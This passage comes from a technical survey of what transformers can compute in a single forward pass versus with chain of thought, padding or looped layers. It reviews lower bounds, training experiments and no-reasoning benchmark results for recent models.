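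Later players' messages could depend on their own tables, so fixing the messages separately for every possible table would leave too few candidates. Chen and colleagues avoid this by first choosing a set of tables that the later players cannot yet tell apart. The next messages to those players are then the same for every table in the set, so the proof only has to fix them once.

The resulting theorem says that an L-layer decoder cannot solve the task for L tables if

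$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where n is the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a width that grows only as a power of log n is enough. One more layer can therefore replace an exponentially larger width.

Prompts used in practice are far too short to meet the condition. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so a model of GPT-3's width, which delivers 196,608 bits per token, meets the condition only for prompts of more than about $10^{1355}$ tokens. The theorem proves a trade-off between depth and width, but it doesn't predict when a real model will fail.

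The lower bound also doesn't separate TC^0 from any larger class. Looking up entries in a fixed number of tables is in AC^0, so constant-depth circuits can solve the task even though a decoder with a particular number of narrow layers cannot. The proof depends on the decoder's mask. Encoders, whose tokens attend in both directions, can solve the task with about log L layers, because the tokens holding the tables can use the final token to start combining tables before the earlier lookups finish. Chen and colleagues show that a comparable lower bound for encoders would imply a major advance on the open problem of proving lower bounds for threshold circuits.

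### Limits that depend on a conjecture about cycles

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a chain of lookups that does have a shortcut for decoders. Each hop goes from a token to its previous occurrence, then moves one position right. In the string baebcabebdea, one hop from the final a leads to b, and a second hop leads to c.

A decoder can follow k hops in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. Every position first finds where one hop leads, then reads the result stored there, which gives it two hops. Repeating this read gives it four hops, then eight. This works because every hop leads to an earlier position and doesn't depend on a part of the question that appears only at the end. In Chen and colleagues' task, the final token prevents this doubling.

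Trained models followed the same pattern. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 100 tokens with up to 16 hops. Four layers worked well for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate steps of the construction.

To show that fewer layers are not enough, Sanford and colleagues compare a transformer to a network of machines, each with much less memory than the input needs. In every round, each machine can do any amount of computation on its own data, then exchange a limited amount of data with the others. The network can simulate a transformer layer of limited width in a constant number of rounds. It is widely conjectured that the machines need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2. If the conjecture is true, a narrow transformer needs a number of layers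 proportional to log k to follow k hops when k grows as a suitable power of the prompt's length.

This conjecture is stronger than the assumption that TC^0 ≠ L. A constant number of rounds is enough for every problem in NC^1, as Altabaa and colleagues note, and an ordinary computer can distinguish the rings in logarithmic memory. The conjecture therefore implies that NC^1 ≠ L. It also implies how fast the number of layers has to grow, whereas TC^0 ≠ L only implies that no fixed number is enough for connectivity.

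Sanford's and Chen's groups let the transformer's weights change with the prompt's length. Yang and colleagues point out that their depth results for C-RASP use a single set of weights for all lengths and don't rely on a conjecture. Their results are therefore more relevant to whether a trained model will work on longer inputs, although they cover only the transformers that C-RASP describes.

### Newer bounds

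Researchers extended the communication arguments to more tasks and architectures in 2026 but did not bring the multi-layer bound close to practical sizes. Ye, He and colleagues (*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, 2026) added linear-attention layers, which process the prompt with a recurrent state. They proved that L − 1 ordinary attention layers cannot solve the task for L tables even if each is followed by $2^{3L^2}$ linear ones, provided that $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L-2}}$. For two tables, one ordinary layer and 4,096 linear layers cannot solve the task, though three ordinary layers can. The exponent of n in the condition is then 1/1,024, even smaller than in the original theorem. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, 2026) used Chen and colleagues' theorem to find a function that is hard for narrow transformers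 but easy for very shallow quantum circuits, but their bound is also weaker than the original.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives a much larger gap between one layer and two. The prompt lists the links of a graph, each as a source token followed by a target token, and the model has to find where the only link from a given point leads. One layer can find the source token, but the answer is in the next token, which contains no information about its source. To get around this, a one-layer model must deliver a number of bits proportional to the number of links, which can reach about N² for N points. With two layers, the first can copy each source into the token after it, and the second can look up the target.

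Two layers with about N log N bits each are enough for a full depth-first search, which follows one path until it reaches a dead end and then backtracks. The model generates one step of the search in each pass. Ma and Sojoudi also show that a model with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links ahead before choosing a step, so a model with ten layers can look 129 links ahead. They checked all their theorems in Lean.

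Chen and colleagues' method counts the bits in each message, so it needs a limit on numerical precision. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) proves the first multi-layer bounds that hold even for exact real numbers, but they apply to architectures other than the ordinary transformer. The task is to return the i-th of n bits when i comes after the bits. No fixed number of small recurrent, state-space or masked linear-attention layers can do this for every n, because these layers have to compress all n bits before they reach i. In the paper's experiments, all three architectures failed at 64 bits with up to four layers. A single small layer of ordinary attention can solve the task, since the last token can look up the bit directly. No comparable bound is known for ordinary transformers with several layers and exact arithmetic, even if each position can attend only to earlier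 ones.

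## What trained models do without written reasoning

If a method for solving a task fits within a model's layers, some setting of the weights solves the task, but training may never find that setting. To test what trained models can do, researchers make them answer immediately, without intermediate tokens. In small models, they also study how the model computes the answer.

These experiments cannot confirm or refute the TC^0 theorem. Parity is in TC^0, so the TC^0 limit cannot be why a transformer fails to learn it. Success on short five-cup games does not contradict the theorem either, because a few rounds of pairwise combination are enough to solve them. Experiments at limited lengths can show whether a particular model has enough layers for a task, or which method it learned in training.

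### Two algorithms for tracking rearrangements

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated how models trained to track rearrangements of objects do so internally. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements for three objects and another million for five, and trained models to output the state after each rearrangement. Their default model was Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained to predict ordinary text.

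A model could apply one more move in each layer, but 12 layers would then cover only the first dozen or so states. For three objects, it could use the constant-depth method that keeps a sign and a running sum. It could also double the number of combined moves in each layer, which Li, Guo and Andreas call the associative algorithm. If $h_{t,l}$ is what position t stores after layer l, the rule is

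$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

At position 8, layer 1 combines moves 7 and 8, layer 2 extends this to moves 5 through 8, and layer 3 to moves 1 through 8. The model computes this tree of pairwise combinations for every position at once.

To tell the methods apart, the researchers used activation patching. They changed the first move of a sequence, ran the model on the changed version, and overwrote some of its internal vectors with those from the original run. If the original answer came back, the overwritten vectors carried the information about the first move. For a sequence of eight moves, the methods predict how many positions, counted from the start, the researchers have to overwrite:

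| Layers completed | One move per layer | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

With the constant-depth method, the number would jump to the full length after a few layers, however long the sequence.

The trained models showed two versions of the doubling pattern. Some followed the associative algorithm. Others computed early on whether the moves so far amounted to an even or odd number of swaps, and used doubling for the rest of the answer. In the second group, some heads in the early layers attended to the odd moves, which is consistent with counting them. The researchers found no such heads in the first group. Simple classifiers trained to predict the current state from each layer's vectors gave matching results, with accuracy that grew roughly exponentially with depth.

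Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the full constant-depth method, even for three objects. The models had therefore learned a method whose depth grows with length for a problem that doesn't require it. This result comes from training rather than the TC^0 limit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the patterns are necessary signs of each algorithm but don't prove that the model uses it.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the training length and then failed abruptly. In models that computed the parity first, the parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the state did. Models with the plain associative algorithm generally did better on longer sequences.

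The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity version. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity version if they started from random weights. Training on parity first steered models to the parity version, while untrained models that first learned to predict artificial documents with recurring topics always ended up with the associative one. Researchers don't yet know whether language models use either algorithm to follow situations described in ordinary prose.

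### Why parity is hard to learn

Several theoretical models of the transformer can express parity at every length, but trained transformers have difficulty with it. Those that learn it at one length usually fail on longer strings, as Liu and colleagues' models did. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this difficulty to how strongly the answer depends on each bit.

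The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. On 101-bit inputs, it is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for the function that returns the first bit.

A head that spreads its attention over n positions changes its output by only about 1/n when one bit flips. To compute parity, the network has to turn each of these tiny changes into the opposite answer. It can amplify them with large weights or with layer normalization, which magnifies small differences when a vector's spread is small. Hahn and Rofin proved that

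$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where s is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads, C increases with the size of the weights, and B measures the amplification by layer normalization. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all inputs. For parity, s = n, so the right side is about 5 at 100 bits and 270 at a million. For majority and the first bit, it doesn't grow with n.

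The same amplification applies to any error in the weights. Hahn and Rofin proved that for a wide enough transformer that computes parity, even a tiny random change to the weights ruins the answers once the input is long enough. If the correct outputs are +1 and −1, the mean squared change in the output approaches 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs 0. The solutions are therefore isolated points in the space of possible weights, and gradient descent, which moves in small steps, is unlikely to find them. A model close to a solution can be accurate at the training length but fail on longer strings.

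In one set of experiments, ten encoders were trained for each function and input length, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the output's sensitivity to small random changes in the weights rose steadily with input length. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, this sensitivity jumped just as the training error fell to zero.

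The preference for low sensitivity also appeared when Hahn and Rofin trained models on random functions of 10 bits, using 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The models' guesses on the unseen inputs formed a less sensitive function than the real one. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work that extends the finding to outputs other than yes or no, where lower sensitivity was also associated with solutions that tolerate changes in the weights.

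The theorems describe the limit of very long inputs and apply to encoders, while most language models are decoders. They also concern the shape of the error surface, not the path training takes across it. Within that scope, they explain a failure that the TC^0 bound cannot. When a model outputs the running parity after every bit, each new output depends only on the previous output and one input bit. The solutions Hahn and Rofin found for this task were robust to small changes in the weights even at lengths of about 300.

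### Making a deployed model answer at once

Many commercial models reason in tokens that the user may not see, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the model computed it in one pass. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told each model to reply with only a number and showed it ten solved examples in that format. With Anthropic's models, the user can write the beginning of the reply, so Greenblatt began it with "Answer:", which leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. For most other models, he put "Answer:" at the end of the question.

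Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt gave it 20 examples and wrote the start of its replies through the OpenRouter service. He counted every response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter didn't return the text, which would inflate its scores.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a low reasoning-effort setting and an instruction to give the final answer as the first token. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens in 71,000 test samples with and without filler, though this check relies on OpenAI's own count. An answer several tokens long takes several forward passes, so in all these tests only the first token strictly comes from a single pass.

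### Mathematics and filler tokens

Early tests found no benefit from meaningless extra tokens. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, from Redwood Research, reports that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better when text such as "a b c d e" came before the answer. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) reviewed similar results for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on common question-answering and mathematics tests, but cautioned that these results did not show whether larger models would fail too. They also showed that a language model can learn to use filler tokens on a narrow algorithmic task with special training.

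Greenblatt's results from late 2025 show that the caution was justified. One test used generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99, and the other used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. The filler was numbers counting up from 1, placed after the question. In another condition, the prompt repeated the question several times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

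| Model | Arithmetic | Question 10 times | Filler to 100 | Competition problems | Question 5 times | Filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 10.3 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |

Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model with a measurable gain. More filler is not always better. Opus 4.5 scored 58.7% on arithmetic with filler counting to 100 and 55.5% with filler counting to 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, but repeating the question raised it to 68.3%.

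A reader suggested that the longer prompt might help only by signaling that a correct answer matters. To test this, Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler and then left it out. The model scored 45.8% on competition problems, almost the same as with no mention of filler, and 51.1% when the filler was included. Calling the filler "distractor tokens" made no difference, and rows of dots or dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting, so the gain evidently comes from the extra positions.

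This fits the theory of padding, in which extra tokens add width but no depth. Repeating the question may have a further advantage. A decoder processes the first words of a question without access to the later ones, but when it processes the second copy, it can use the whole first copy.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found direct evidence that models compute at the filler positions. It studied two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks that involved recalling facts, combining numbers and manipulating strings. Attention carried information from the question through the filler to the answer. Copying the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one question's run into another's swapped the answers.

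None of these scores tests the TC^0 limit, because basic arithmetic is in TC^0, and so is evaluating any expression with at most seven operations. The errors show that a model's weights don't implement a reliable method in the layers available. Extra positions corrected some of these errors without adding a layer, so depth alone cannot have caused the ones they corrected.

Greenblatt also expressed the scores as a time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that a model has a 50% chance of solving. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) uses Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a strong high-school competitor would take, which it notes is an important weakness. Opus 4.5 solved about half of the three-to-four-minute problems when it saw the question five times. For most models that benefited from repetition, it lengthened the horizon by about 30%.

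The time a person needs to solve a problem is a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. In one of the three-to-four-minute problems, the task is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. A person may need a while to see that the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105, but the calculation is short, and Opus 4.5 got it right. Recalling a memorized answer would take even fewer steps. Greenblatt rejected several better-known problem sets because Opus 4.5 immediately solved 80% to 90% of their problems, regardless of difficulty, which suggests that the answers were in its training data.

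### Chains of facts

Chained questions require lookups in a fixed order. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall the age, 86, before it can look up the element, radon. The second lookup can start only in a layer after the one that produces the first result.

A model can still reach a correct answer through a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States", so the researchers excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by training Llama 3 8B,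 GPT-4o and other models on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Both cases require two lookups, so a lack of layers does not obviously explain the difference, and how a model learned a fact seems to matter.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) uses questions that link real facts by numbers, so the first and last items are unlikely to have ever appeared together. One question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. Each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

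| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler to 300 | 60% | 34% |

The GPT-4 figures are its best scores across the plain, filler and repeated-question prompts. On chains of four facts, every model scored at or near chance.

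These results come closer to measuring depth than the mathematics scores do, but they don't isolate it. Models did better at summing several facts, which they can recall in parallel, than at following a chain of the same number of facts. This suggests that chains are harder partly because each step depends on the one before, though Greenblatt had expected a larger difference. In another test, the prompt contained a table for every step, so Opus 4.5 didn't have to recall anything. With the question and tables repeated, it followed two and three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time. It therefore had enough layers for four lookups in a prompt, even though it could not chain four facts from memory. Either recall takes more layers than reading a table, or it is less reliable at each step.

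A chain with a fixed number of lookups is in AC^0, so failure at four facts says nothing about the TC^0 bound.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does much better without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives its accuracy on 37 benchmarks, 31 of which ask for short answers. Here is a selection:

| Task | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
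| Chains of up to ten lookups | 1,000 | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 188 | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 900 | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 897 | 77% |
| Grid puzzles with a rule to infer (ARC-AGI-2) | 161 | 55% |
| Sudoku | 534 | 31% |
| KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid | 219 | 15% |

The competition problems seem to be Greenblatt's set with a few left out, on which Opus 4.5 had scored 45%.

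Adding 500 counting tokens as filler also raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 14.6) and its score on science questions by 3.7 points. On a set of 106 numerical questions about strategy, however, adding just ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra in mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the figure could be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

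The estimate from the wider set of benchmarks is similar but depends heavily on assumptions. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks, so a curve fitted to the short-answer results gives an implausible 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, with a score of zero on each, lowers this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved gives 9 minutes. The post's final estimate is 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the horizon is only one to two minutes, with or without the imaginary benchmarks.

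Sanford and colleagues' construction follows ten hops of a similar kind in five layers, so Astra's perfect accuracy on ten lookups doesn't mean it is near the limit of its depth. Generalized sudoku, with boards of any size, is NP-complete and therefore outside TC^0 if TC^0 ≠ NP. But a benchmark contains boards of limited size, so a score of 31% could reflect too few layers or a poor method, and the theorem doesn't show which.

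Astra may differ from earlier models in depth as well as in training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra runs some of its layers more than once per token. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI responded that Astra's computational depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. When answering immediately, GPT-4 solved 17% of Greenblatt's competition problems, and Astra solved 77% of what seems to be nearly the same set. If Pachocki is right, Astra achieved this with at most twice GPT-4's depth. GPT-4's low scores would then be weak evidence about what a network of its depth can compute, because better training or greater width might have raised them without more layers.

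## How generated tokens and repeated layers add serial computation

A language model runs a forward pass for every token it writes. If it reasons before it answers, the intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, let it perform far more steps in sequence than it has layers. Padding tokens also lengthen the text, but because of how information can travel through a decoder, they do not add sequential steps.

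### Where information can travel

The vectors in a decoder form a grid, with one column per position and one row per layer. Each layer reads only the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones, so information can move up a column or diagonally up into a later column, but never down. A result that first appears in layer 50 can reach later positions only at layer 51 or above.

When the model generates a token, it keeps the earlier columns' keys and values for every layer and adds one new column. Layer 51 of that column can read what earlier positions had computed by layer 50, so the stored values can't carry results from a higher layer to a lower one. Only the new token can, because the top layer determines it and its embedding enters the next column at the bottom.

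A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, but the next pass can build on it using all of the model's layers. Li and colleagues describe writing a token back as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to 0. An 80-layer model that answers immediately applies 80 layers in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens first, the longest chain of dependent layers is 1,001 × 80 = 80,080.

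After 1,000 padding tokens, the longest chain of serial computation is still 80 layers. The same is true if the model writes the filler but only ever writes dots, because a token that is always the same can't carry a result to later steps. Li and colleagues use this to explain a 2022 experiment in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly.

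### One written state per swap

In the five-cup game, a model can write the ball's position after every swap. Here are the eight swaps from the earlier example, with the ball starting under cup 1:

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Swap to apply | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 1–5 | 2–4 | 1–3 | 3–5 |
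| Token written | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each pass has to find one swap and apply it to one position, so it needs the same few layers whether there are eight swaps or eight thousand.

Finding the right swap is harder. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) uses layer normalization to do it. In pass t, an attention head averages a value that is 1 for the start marker and 0 for the others over t tokens, which gives 1/t. At the t-th swap, the model computes the same number from the swap's position. Normalization turns the pair (1/t, 1) into a vector of fixed length whose direction depends only on t. The dot product of two such vectors is largest when their values of t are equal, so attention can pick out the t-th swap.

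This works in theory for any length, but the scores get very close. For swaps 1,000 and 1,001, the dot product falls short of a perfect match by only about 5 parts in $10^{13}$, which is too small a difference to detect in 32-bit arithmetic. A real model needs another way to track its position, such as numbering the moves as it writes them.

### How power grows with the number of tokens

The same method works for any finite automaton. With n + 1 generated tokens, a transformer can therefore recognize any regular language, which a single pass cannot do unless TC^0 = NC^1. Merrill and Sabharwal extend the method to Turing machines, whose memory is a tape that a movable head reads and writes.

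Each generated token records one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The whole tape can't fit in one token, so the transformer uses these records to find the symbol under the head. It adds up the moves to get the head's position, then looks for the most recent token that wrote there. A transformer can therefore simulate t steps of the machine by generating t tokens.

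An ordinary computer can also simulate the transformer. There are n + t columns to compute, and each position attends to at most n + t others, so the time is roughly $(n+t)^2$. To save memory, the computer can store only the generated tokens and recompute everything else, because a single pass takes just logarithmic memory. If CoT(t) stands for the problems that transformers can solve with about t generated tokens, then

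$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{CoT}(t) \;\subseteq\; \mathrm{SPACE}(t + \log n)$$

and CoT(t) also lies within time $n^2 + t^2$, up to factors of log n.

| Generated tokens | Problems solvable |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Within L by this theorem; within TC^0 by later proofs |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, including the five-cup game |
| Proportional to n² | Includes finding a path along one-way links |
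| Any polynomial number | Exactly P |

The constructions assume averaging hard attention, numbers with about log(n + t) bits, and normalization that can apply to a chosen part of a vector. Simulating a Turing machine also requires each position to attend only to strictly earlier ones. The upper limits hold without these assumptions about attention and normalization. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the constructions don't show that training will find such weights.

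Generating a linear number of tokens probably isn't enough for a transformer to recognize every context-free language. If it were, a computer could recognize all of them in about n² time. The fastest known general method takes as long as multiplying n × n matrices, or about $n^{2.25}$ steps by OpenAI's November 2026 result.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that even transformers whose heads copy from a single position can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited, although one pass of such a transformer stays within AC^0.

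### One gate per token

Li and colleagues start from circuits instead of Turing machines. They prove that T generated tokens are enough to simulate any circuit with T two-input gates. The position vectors describe the wiring. In each pass, attention fetches the values of the next gate's inputs, the feed-forward block applies the gate, and the model writes the result. The following circuit tests whether exactly one of two bits is 1, for the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$:

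| Gate | Computes | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| A | NOT $x_1$ | 0 |
| B | NOT $x_2$ | 1 |
| C | $x_1$ AND B | 1 |
| D | $x_2$ AND A | 0 |
| E | C OR D | 1 |

The construction needs only constant precision and a width proportional to log n. At constant precision, a chain of thought provably adds power, because a transformer can compute the parity of a long string with a linear number of tokens but not in a single pass. At log precision, the gain depends on the conjecture that TC^0 is smaller than the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The position vectors may describe an unrelated circuit for each input length, so this theorem, unlike Merrill and Sabharwal's, is about non-uniform circuit families.

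Li and colleagues tested the theory by training decoders of width 512 in three ways. The first group learned to give only the answer, and the second learned to write intermediate results first. The third learned to output the intermediate results beside the input tokens in one pass, without reading them back. The second and third groups had the same extra information in training, so comparing them isolates the effect of feeding results back.

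Models without a chain of thought were mostly about 20% accurate at composing rearrangements of five objects, the same as guessing one of five positions. Only models with a chain solved the task well. A chain also improved shallow models' accuracy by a similarly large amount on evaluating circuits, a problem that is complete for P. On addition modulo 7, shallow models from the third group did well at moderate lengths, as expected for a problem with a parallel solution, though a chain still helped on longer inputs.

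The remaining task was to square a number r repeatedly modulo a prime p. Cryptographers believe that this has no parallel shortcut for suitable large moduli. A transformer with a chain of thought needs only one layer to do it. But the experiment used only numbers below 1,000, so the values soon repeat. For r = 3 and p = 7, they are 3, 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on. A model could count the squarings and look up the answer, so its failure to do this in one pass is a failure of training, not evidence of a depth limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't meet the technical conditions of the cryptographic assumption.

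*Ceiling of a Task* reports a cleaner test, using even rearrangements of five objects. Four-layer models that wrote the running result after each move were always right, for up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote no intermediate results, but were trained to predict the running result at every position, could track about 8 moves with 2 layers, 30 with 4 layers and 110 with 8 layers.

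In the same experiments, models that wrote only every second result, or fewer, stayed at chance. Four layers can combine far more than two moves, so depth cannot be the reason. In larger models, too, a chain makes a solution possible but doesn't guarantee it. On problems posed in words, Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 62% of those with four moves and 29% of those with eight when it used a chain. Without a chain, no Qwen3 model in the test exceeded 3%.

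### How few tokens are enough

A model that could combine 30 swaps in one pass would need to write only 34 states for 1,000 swaps, but that number still grows in proportion to the length of the list. For a problem outside TC^0, a number of tokens proportional to log n is never enough, but this leaves open whether some number between log n and n would be.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved much stronger bounds for heads that copy from a single position. Their argument for parity extends Hahn's method of drawing attention to a few fixed tokens:

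1. Fix some of the input bits so that they attract the heads' attention. Every vector computed from the input then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with n.
2. Fix the few bits that determine the first token of the chain, then those that determine the second, and so on.
3. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this settles every token, including the answer, while most of the input bits are still free.
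4. Flip one free bit. The parity changes but the answer doesn't, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two inputs.

A chain therefore needs a number of tokens proportional to n to compute parity, find a median, or compute the middle digit of a product of two n-digit binary numbers. Known chains come within a factor of log n of these bounds. For multiplication, this requires a method based on the Fourier transform, which takes about n log n tokens, whereas the school method takes about n². Regular languages need no chain if they are in AC^0 and a chain of linear length otherwise.

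These are worst-case bounds, and they don't apply to heads that can average. At log precision, such a head can count the 1s in a string, so parity needs no chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether more realistic transformers can learn to use much shorter chains. In their experiments with up to 500 bits, models learned parity if they wrote at least about every third intermediate result.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, limit communication instead. In their model, when a transformer computes a token, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens can cross any dividing line in the text. Under this limit, the number of generated tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input's length when the task is to compute a majority, find a path along one-way links, or decide whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one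 to a multiple of m. Following a chain of k pointers takes at most k generated tokens, however long the table of pointers is.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved much as this predicts on all three linear problems. On inputs of size 5 to 101, its accuracy quickly fell to chance with reasoning turned off but was almost perfect with reasoning on, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly linearly with input size. It used more reasoning tokens than it needed, since 200 words of visible reasoning were enough for nearly perfect answers to the triplet and path problems at the largest size.

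However, the communication model is a doubtful guide to what transformers can do in one pass. In that model, majority is hard and parity is easy, but the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned majority and failed at parity. A single averaging head can compute majority at log precision, so the linear growth on that task reflects how GPT-5.2 counts rather than a requirement for all transformers.

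### Repeating a block of layers

A looped transformer adds depth without generating tokens. It runs a few initial layers, repeats a middle block several times, and finishes with a few final layers. Each repetition takes as input the full vectors that the previous one produced at every position. If the number of repetitions is fixed, the result is an ordinary deeper transformer, and one pass stays within TC^0. Looping can take the model beyond TC^0 only if the number of repetitions grows with the input length.

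TC^d is the class of problems solved by polynomial-size threshold circuits whose depth grows as $(\log n)^d$. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers with polynomial padding and layers repeated on the order of $(\log n)^d$ times recognize exactly the languages in TC^d, under the looser kind of uniformity when d is at least 1. The result assumes averaging hard attention and normalization of selected parts of a vector.

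One direction of the proof is short because each repetition is a constant-depth circuit, and stacking them gives the required depth. For the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal first use about log n repetitions to find paths in a graph. That problem is complete for NL, so the padded transformer can then solve every problem in NL. This includes working out the details of any circuit that a log-memory program can print. Further repetitions evaluate that circuit level by level.

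The number of times a transformer must repeat its layers to evaluate a circuit grows with the circuit's depth, while the number of tokens it needs in a chain of thought grows with the number of gates. For a balanced tree of two-input gates over 1,024 bits, a chain of thought that writes one gate at a time needs 1,023 tokens, but a loop needs about 10 repetitions. To track a million swaps of five cups, the looped construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* repeats its eight-layer block 20 times and uses 169 layers in all, while a chain of thought takes a million sequential passes.

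*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) proves this difference formally. With $(\log n)^k$ repetitions and enough width, looped transformers can solve every problem in non-uniform TC^k. A model that writes the same number of tokens stays within TC^(k−1). The proof of this second bound divides the tokens into blocks of log n. Each block adds only constant depth, for the same reason that log n tokens keep a transformer within TC^0, so the depth grows with the number of blocks, $(\log n)^{k-1}$. If TC^(k−1) and TC^k differ, loops are strictly more powerful than written tokens for the same number of steps.

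Loops reduce waiting time but not the total amount of computation. Twenty repetitions over a million positions update 20 million columns, while the chain adds only one million new columns. Xu and Sato argue that a loop takes about as long as writing a token, because hardware can update the columns in parallel. They also prove that written tokens have an advantage over the deterministic loops in their comparison, because a model can draw tokens at random and use the samples to estimate the number of solutions to some problems.

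### Feeding back vectors instead of words

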